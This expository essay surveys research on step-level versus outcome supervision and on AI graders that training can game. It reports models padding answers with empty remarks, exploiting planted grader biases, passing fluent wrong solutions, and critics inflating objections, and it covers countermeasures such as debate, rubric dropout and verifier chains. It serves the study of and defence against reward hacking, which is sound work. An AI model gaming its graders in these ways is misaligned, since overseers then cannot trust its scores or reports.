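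Jia and colleagues prove that examples of the options are enough for both, at least for learning from a fixed collection of past runs. They look for step rewards that add up to the observed total in every run, then train on those rewards as if someone had supplied them. The data needed for their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is slower than exponential but still a factor of 8,000 for 20 steps.

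*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a more modest but definite advantage for step labels. Someone who knows only that an answer is wrong has to search all n steps for the faulty one. By the paper's calculation, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The result of Jia and colleagues allows for a gap of that size.

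In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that outcomes are often sufficient for agents that gather their own data, too. They also construct a two-step task that is easy to learn from step rewards. When the agent learns from outcomes instead, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of features of the situation that affect the reward.

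These theorems fit language models less well than they may seem to. In the proof by Jia and colleagues, different runs pass through the same situations, so one run provides information about another. A language model's situation is everything written so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation, and the researchers note that the advantage of counting steps instead of trajectories then mostly disappears. The theorems also define process supervision as seeing the true reward for each step, where the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Under that definition, both kinds of supervision contain the same information at different levels of detail. But a rater who marks a false step behind a correct answer adds information that no amount of outcome data can supply.

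### Testing graders on right answers with wrong steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether graders can find such steps. Each of its 3,400 cases is a solution to a mathematics problem, and the grader must find the first mistake or conclude there is none. The test is also the source of the 51.8% figure for faulty reasoning among right answers on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. For grade-school problems, the share was 3.5%. The usual score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, so a grader can't do well by always reporting a mistake or never reporting one.

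Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team at Alibaba, used this test in their comparison of labels from rollouts, an AI judge and people. The detailed figures show why the grader trained on rollouts was the worst at locating errors:

| Training labels | Grade school: first error found | Grade school: flawless solutions accepted | Olympiad: first error found | Olympiad: flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
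| Rollouts | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| AI judgments | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human labels | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

On easy problems, the grader trained on rollout labels found the most errors. On olympiad problems, the same grader reported errors in 59% of the error-free solutions. This is expected if the labels measure the completer's chances of reaching the right answer. A sound step in a hard problem is labeled 0 whenever all eight continuations fail, so the grader learns to treat difficult steps as bad.

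Zhang and colleagues also examined 259 olympiad-level solutions that had the right answer but a faulty step. The grader from *Math-Shepherd* located the fault in 14.7% of them, the better of two implicit graders in 20.8%, and a grader trained on human labels in 28.2%. The best grader of similar size located it in 56.0%. To train that grader, the team ran rollouts, had an AI model judge the same solutions, and kept only those where both methods agreed on where the first mistake was. In a trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data. Outcomes are therefore useful for checking an AI judge but work poorly in place of one.

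*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that step labels matter. The best grader in its comparison had large-scale step supervision, while one trained on automatically generated stand-in labels scored very low. However, a general model may not need such training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when simply asked to find the mistake, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's best specialized grader.

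### Graders that never see results

A general model that judges steps without the answer seems to be the clearest exception to the claim that AI graders bring outcomes back. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* goes a step further and trains a specialized grader with no step labels and no final answers. The software inserts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and asks how likely a language model finds those signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three successive steps. The possible verdicts then score as follows:

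| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 is the first mistake | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 is the first mistake | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 3 is the first mistake | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| No mistake | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

The software scores several solutions together, using the verdicts on earlier ones as examples for later ones, and trains the grader to give the verdicts with the highest joint score. Verdicts that agree in this way can still be wrong. The joint score could become misleadingly high when every solution got the same verdict, so the researchers had to correct for that.

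The grader's average score on ProcessBench was 48, compared with about 37 when the underlying model judged each solution separately. When the researchers used the grader as the only source of reward for a small mathematics model, that model's average accuracy on three tests was about 4 points higher than after training on final answers. So step scores can train a model without anyone checking the results of the work being scored, at least in mathematics, where sound steps usually lead to right answers.

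Outcomes may still have shaped the underlying model. The paper states that the model's later training used no labels for the correctness of steps, which leaves open whether it used final answers. Developers often train models on solutions selected because their final answers were right. Ordinary text also contains outcomes, such as textbook solutions that work and programmers' online explanations of why their code crashed. A model trained on all this has probably learned something about what tends to succeed.

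This dependence is weaker than the one in rollout labels. If the flattering phrase in the bolt email wins over the recipient, that success doesn't raise the phrase's score, just as it wouldn't under a procedure based on other people's track record. The phrase could score higher only if the model had already learned that flattery works and counted that as a reason to approve. PRIME, by contrast, keeps retraining the grader on the agent's own successes, so a hack that works now can earn a higher step score later.

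Outcomes can also influence graders when developers choose among them. In a common test, each grader picks one of several solutions, and developers count how often the pick has the right answer. A grader may therefore score better by overlooking a faulty step in a solution with the right answer than by rejecting that solution. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this effect in graders that other teams had released. In four of them, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, more than 40% of the time. Since the lowest score largely determines a solution's rank, these graders were often judging the answer. A grader could drift this way even if its training data contained no results, because the developer keeps the version that picks the most right answers.

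ProcessBench reduces this pressure, but its step judgments still depend partly on results. Its raters had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over steps when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions and answers. The researchers also discarded the solutions, under 1%, in which the raters found no mistake but the final answer was wrong.

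## Whether AI graders can be gamed in turn

After MONA was announced, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how to use it to train an agent that operates a computer. He imagined the agent taking about a trillion small actions. No company could hire enough people to rate that many, so in his example three AI models would debate each action, with one arguing for it, one arguing against it and one judging. But Kokotajlo worried that the agent would learn to "hack the judges" by taking actions that look good to them and accomplish nothing.

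Shah replied that the answer depended on which failure Kokotajlo had in mind. The agent in the example sounded less capable than a person, and Shah didn't see why it would hack its judge. He thought debate was unnecessary in that case, since an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps an AI one, would be enough. Another participant expected ratings from a person with AI debaters to stay useful at least until agents became superhuman. As a remedy, Kokotajlo himself had suggested using copies of the agent as judges and giving them longer to think, so that the judges would improve along with the agent.

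Later experiments don't support Shah's confidence when the grader is an AI model. Very small language models have learned to fool graders many times their size. A model tries many things during training, and training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can learn to fool a grader without being cunning.

### The regress argument

A developer who distrusts a grader can add a second one to check it, but Kokotajlo's worry then applies to the second grader too:

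1. An AI grader is an imperfect stand-in for a good judge, so it scores some bad steps too high.
2. Training makes high-scoring steps more common, so it finds the grader's errors and exploits them.
3. A second grader that checks the first is also an imperfect stand-in.
4. Training against both therefore finds the errors that get past both, and a third grader or a tenth changes nothing.

If this is right, gaming moves up a level each time and never ends.

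The argument leaves out how large the errors are. Suppose a grader's score is a proposal's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A proposal that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average and 1 point overrated. Selecting for high scores still selects for quality, but quality rises on average only half as much as the score. Gaming becomes a problem when the agent runs out of easy ways to improve its work but still has easy ways to increase the error.

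Extra graders also help. If the first approves 10% of bad steps and the second approves 10% of those, only 1% get past both. If the two share most of their blind spots, and the second approves 80% of the bad steps that the first missed, 8% get through. Training then reinforces the bad steps that both graders approve, so it matters how often the agent comes across them and how much harm they do.

### Adding up step scores

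In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, using a process reward model built from the human labels in PRM800K as the only source of reward. When they added up the step scores, as is usual, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 on five sets of competition problems, down from 39.5 before training.

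The model had learned to talk about how it would solve a problem without solving it. Such remarks scored well, presumably because they contain little that could be wrong. Suppose each remark scores 0.9. Five remarks then total 4.5, and a sixth adds 0.9 more. A real attempt with four sound steps at 0.9 and one mistake at −0.8 totals only 2.8, so the model can score higher by adding empty remarks than by attempting the problem.

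Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the score of the worst step. A sixth remark then adds nothing to the score, and a long solution can score as well as a short one if every step is sound. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The model reached an average of 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from training on final answers, in roughly 30% as many updates. But these scores are from the best saved version, which a developer couldn't have identified without an answer key.

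After about 270 updates, the model began to game the new rule as well, giving empty or irrelevant answers, which contain no bad steps. The grader reads from left to right, so it scores each step without information about whether more will follow. Another variant of the method happened to penalize answers with many steps, and the model began writing its whole answer as one very long step. Cheng and colleagues conclude that gaming is inevitable when a process reward model supplies all the reward, although a better rule can delay it.

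DeepSeek had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a grader that is itself a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", while retraining it takes more computing power. The company also published a graph of a model gaming a different grader, which scored how helpful whole answers were. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final stage of training.

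### Checking the training grader against a better one

Gaming is hard to detect from the reward alone, because the reward goes up whether the work improves or the grader's errors grow. Several groups in 2026 therefore also scored the same answers with a check that training never used. Most of these studies grade whole answers instead of steps, but they are still relevant because short-sighted training treats each step as a complete task.

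*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, so the correct answers served as the second check. The AI graders saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 updates against six of the graders.

| Grader | Solutions it accepted, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
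|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

This model didn't clearly improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the AI graders explain only why its accuracy fell, not why it failed to rise. A model three times as large gained about 5 percentage points from correct-answer rewards but showed no detectable gain from any AI grader.

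The wrong answers that the graders accepted were mostly fluent. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution works out each number correctly, then adds them to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest grader in the table accepted it.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the second check has to be a stronger grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A cheap model graded each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. Every 20 updates, this grader and a stronger one from another company scored the model on a separate set of questions. The two scores rose together until about update 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31%. It then declined while the training grader's score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions,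 the stronger grader's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues point out that if the stronger grader were simply harsher by a constant amount, the two curves would stay the same distance apart, rather than one falling while the other rises. The stronger grader's errors could still change as the model's writing changes, so the divergence is good evidence of gaming but not proof.

### Wrong credit and missing criteria

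Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of what a model newly learns is gaming. Every 25 updates, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (newly credited criteria that three stronger graders all reject) / (all newly credited criteria),

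with each criterion weighted by its importance in the rubric. With a weak training grader, the rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. On science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training grader it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend.

These graders differed only modestly before training. The weak one agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92%. A developer who tested both on ordinary answers might well have chosen the weaker, cheaper one.

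Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak grader made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer only hinted at, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. This overlap suggests that a second grader of the same type would catch fewer of the first one's errors than its overall accuracy implies.

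The strong grader didn't solve the whole problem. The three panel models compared medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer for 86% of the questions, but without it they chose the untrained model's for 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

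An agent can game any rating for conformity, whoever applies the rules. If the procedure for the aircraft project gives an email credit for naming the part, the load and the temperature, an agent can earn full marks for a pointless email that names all three. Another grader using the same checklist would also give it full marks.

Yang and colleagues had their software ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each update, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't always raise the score. Late in training, the stronger grader scored the 8-billion-parameter model up to 7 points higher on science questions and 2 points higher on medical ones than it did without this change. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method slows gaming but doesn't stop it.

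### Errors that training misses

The second premise of the regress is that training finds the grader's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They deliberately biased a grader toward certain words, a certain layout, a certain tone or self-praise, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each bias on two sets of tasks. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, starting between updates 68 and 478. It generally started sooner if the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training was reinforcing the two together.

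In the other two cases the model never exploited the bias. The researchers think this is because answers to those tasks rarely contain the favored feature, so there was little for training to reinforce. They think the model might have learned to exploit the bias with longer training.

The size of a real training run suggests how rare a grader's error must be to go unexploited. DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each at every one of 10,400 updates, which is about 5.3 million answers. A trick that occurs once in a million answers would turn up about five times, and one that occurs once in a billion would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all. These estimates assume that the trick has to appear all at once. If a weaker version also earns a little extra reward, training can build up the full trick gradually.

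Foresight ratings remove a practical limit on gaming a grader. Nobody can repeat a three-day aircraft project five million times, but a grader can score a proposed email without anyone sending it, so a developer can generate and score many proposals using few resources. An agent could then explore the grader's errors far more thoroughly than it could explore what actually makes a good part.

### Better graders and stronger agents

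The first premise, that graders are imperfect, is hard to deny, but a small imperfection may be tolerable. Checking a step is often easier than thinking of it, so a grader might stay accurate even as the agent improves. In Wang's experiments, graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less severely afterward (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of a grader with a model).

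It is less clear whether the grader's absolute quality or its lead over the agent matters more. If the lead matters, the grader must improve whenever the agent does. Wang compared two pairings of grader and agent. In one, the grader had a larger lead in both size and skill, but was weaker than the grader in the other pairing. The weaker grader lost half of its original ability to reject wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar when they trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak grader. For all three, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

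Both results suggest that the grader's quality matters more than the agent's. However, Wang found that 12 pairings were too few to formally distinguish between the two explanations, and nearly all the graders in that study were at least as large as the agent. Neither study tests an agent far more capable than its grader, the case that worried Kokotajlo.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed grader. The grader could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy rose from slightly below that level to a peak of 72.6%, so a weaker grader can train a model to surpass it. But accuracy then declined while the grader's reward kept rising.

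### Graders and critics with opposing interests

One reply to the regress is to use a grader that gains nothing from the agent's success. This is a sensible precaution, because a grader that shared the agent's reward would have a reason to approve everything. It doesn't prevent gaming, though, which requires only that the grader make mistakes. None of the fixed graders described so far gained anything from a high score, and training exploited them anyway.

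The independence also disappears if the grader learns from results. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, a commenter proposed that a trusted, weaker model should choose among a stronger model's suggestions and learn over time which ones work. A reply pointed out that the stronger model would end up suggesting whatever earns the most reward, and the weaker one would learn to accept it.

A developer can go further and reward a critic for finding fault. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argues that the solution is wrong. The grader reads the solution and the critic's argument, then votes eight times. If six votes favor the solution, its author gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. With the critic, the grader stayed accurate for much longer and the model reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic recovered about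 45% of the accuracy lost by using an imperfect grader. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't need to know when to stop training.

This works against the regress, but the same study contains a clear example of it. In early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections because the grader tended to believe them, and the critic soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think critics will probably game the grader unless something restricts them. They also acknowledge that a short critique may leave out what the grader needs to know, which would be a serious limitation for a design problem that takes a page to explain.

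### A grader for the grader

Ten months after *DeepSeek-R1*, the same company built a model grader after all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. Their grader reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor errors or 1 for a complete proof. Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs, and the grader's training reward was

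1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|.

Under this reward, a grader that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 0 earns full marks even if it has invented the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems the grader lists exist and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of a set of the grader's reports. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score backed by an invented flaw no longer earned full marks.

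The average quality of the grader's reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. But the grader was trained partly to get high scores from that model, so the average could rise without any real improvement. The finished system's results are better evidence. Human experts marked its best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

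The second model has an easier task than the grader, which is the best answer to the third premise. The grader has to search a whole proof for a mistake that may not be there, while the second model only has to check one named objection. But the second model is given only the objections that the grader raises, so it can catch false alarms but not the errors that the grader missed, which are the ones an agent needs to game its grader.

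Shao and colleagues try to catch missed errors by repeating the check. For the hardest problems, their system keeps revising a proof until it passes 64 separate checks or the system runs out of attempts. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a given mistake, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help if the grader can't recognize that type of mistake, because all 64 checks will miss it.

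### Retraining the grader

A developer can also retrain the grader as the agent finds new tricks. Shao and colleagues did so in each round, because a better proof writer produces subtler mistakes. At first, people labeled the new proofs with the help of the grader's reports. In the last two rounds, software did all the labeling by collecting several reports on each proof and having the second model check every objection. A proof got a low score if the second model confirmed enough of the harshest reports, and a score of 1 if no report contained a valid objection. Uncertain cases went to experts or were left out. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

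This procedure helps with mistakes that the grader catches only some of the time. It does harm when the grader never catches a mistake, because the flawed proof gets a score of 1 and the next grader learns from it that such proofs are correct. Someone outside the loop has to notice the problem before it can be fixed.

A team improving a grader can also fit it too closely to a small sample, much as an agent fits itself to a grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted its grader's instructions until the grader matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. With the same instructions, the grader matched human labels 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects.

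### When the grader resembles the agent

Kokotajlo suggests using copies of the agent as graders. A copy has the advantage of the same knowledge as the agent, but it also shares the agent's mistakes and perhaps its preferences. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that leading models preferred their own output to better human work. A grader with this preference would reward an agent of the same type for keeping its current methods and mark down the better ones it should be learning.

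Shao and colleagues saw something similar. When they asked their proof writer to produce a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × grader's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment.

The self-score counts as accurate if it matches the grader's score. The table shows some worked examples, assuming the second model finds nothing wrong with the self-assessment.

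| Proof | Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw that the grader notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw that the grader notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw that the grader misses | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw that the grader misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a flaw raises the model's reward if the grader has noticed the flaw and lowers it by 0.24 if the grader has not. The reward therefore encourages the model to agree with its grader, which is the same as honesty only where the grader is right. The proof writer started every round as a copy of the newly trained grader, so the two could easily have missed the same errors.

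A grader from the same model family as the agent isn't always easier to game. In Wang's experiments, the agents were Qwen models, and the grader that was hardest to game was also a Qwen model, compared with Llama and OLMo graders of similar size. The grader's skill at the task seems to have mattered more than its relationship to the agent.

Outside evaluators can also miss gaming when they share the grader's preferences. When Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias toward self-praise, the trained model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI model compares answers, the biased version scored slightly higher, at 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. The researchers suspect that the AI evaluator favored the habits the model had picked up.

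### Where the chain can end

The regress can stop, because a chain of graders can end in something other than another fallible model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that two kinds of reward held up well against gaming: a fixed rule, such as running a program's tests, and a model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The second works best for short answers and much less well for long writing. A proof in Lean can also end the chain.

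Checking final answers on a small share of problems can help keep training stable. Cheng and colleagues gave their software the correct answers to 800 of 8,000 problems and used step scores for all of them. Training was then about as stable as with final answers alone, and the average score rose to 53.3, the best of any method they tried on that model. In another run they doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at update 365. A few updates earlier, the model had started to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check passed as correct. That check covered only the final answer, so judging the rest of each solution was left to the grader.

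Human labels can end the chain too, although people also make mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit. But the last check doesn't have to be perfect if training never uses it as a reward. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the training grader, too much to score every answer, but they needed it only once every 20 updates. A developer could have used its scores to decide to stop at update 240. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They measured how much the model's answers depend on whether it can see the rubric. With a weak training grader, this dependence stopped shrinking at about the time real progress stopped, while the training reward kept rising.

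Using a check only to decide when to stop exploits its errors far less than using it as a reward, though a developer who tries hundreds of runs and keeps the one that passes still selects for those errors to some extent. For the aircraft project, the last check would probably be a few engineers who audit a sample of the approved proposals. Keeping their verdicts out of training would prevent the agent from learning what they overlook, but it would also prevent the agent from learning from the problems they notice.
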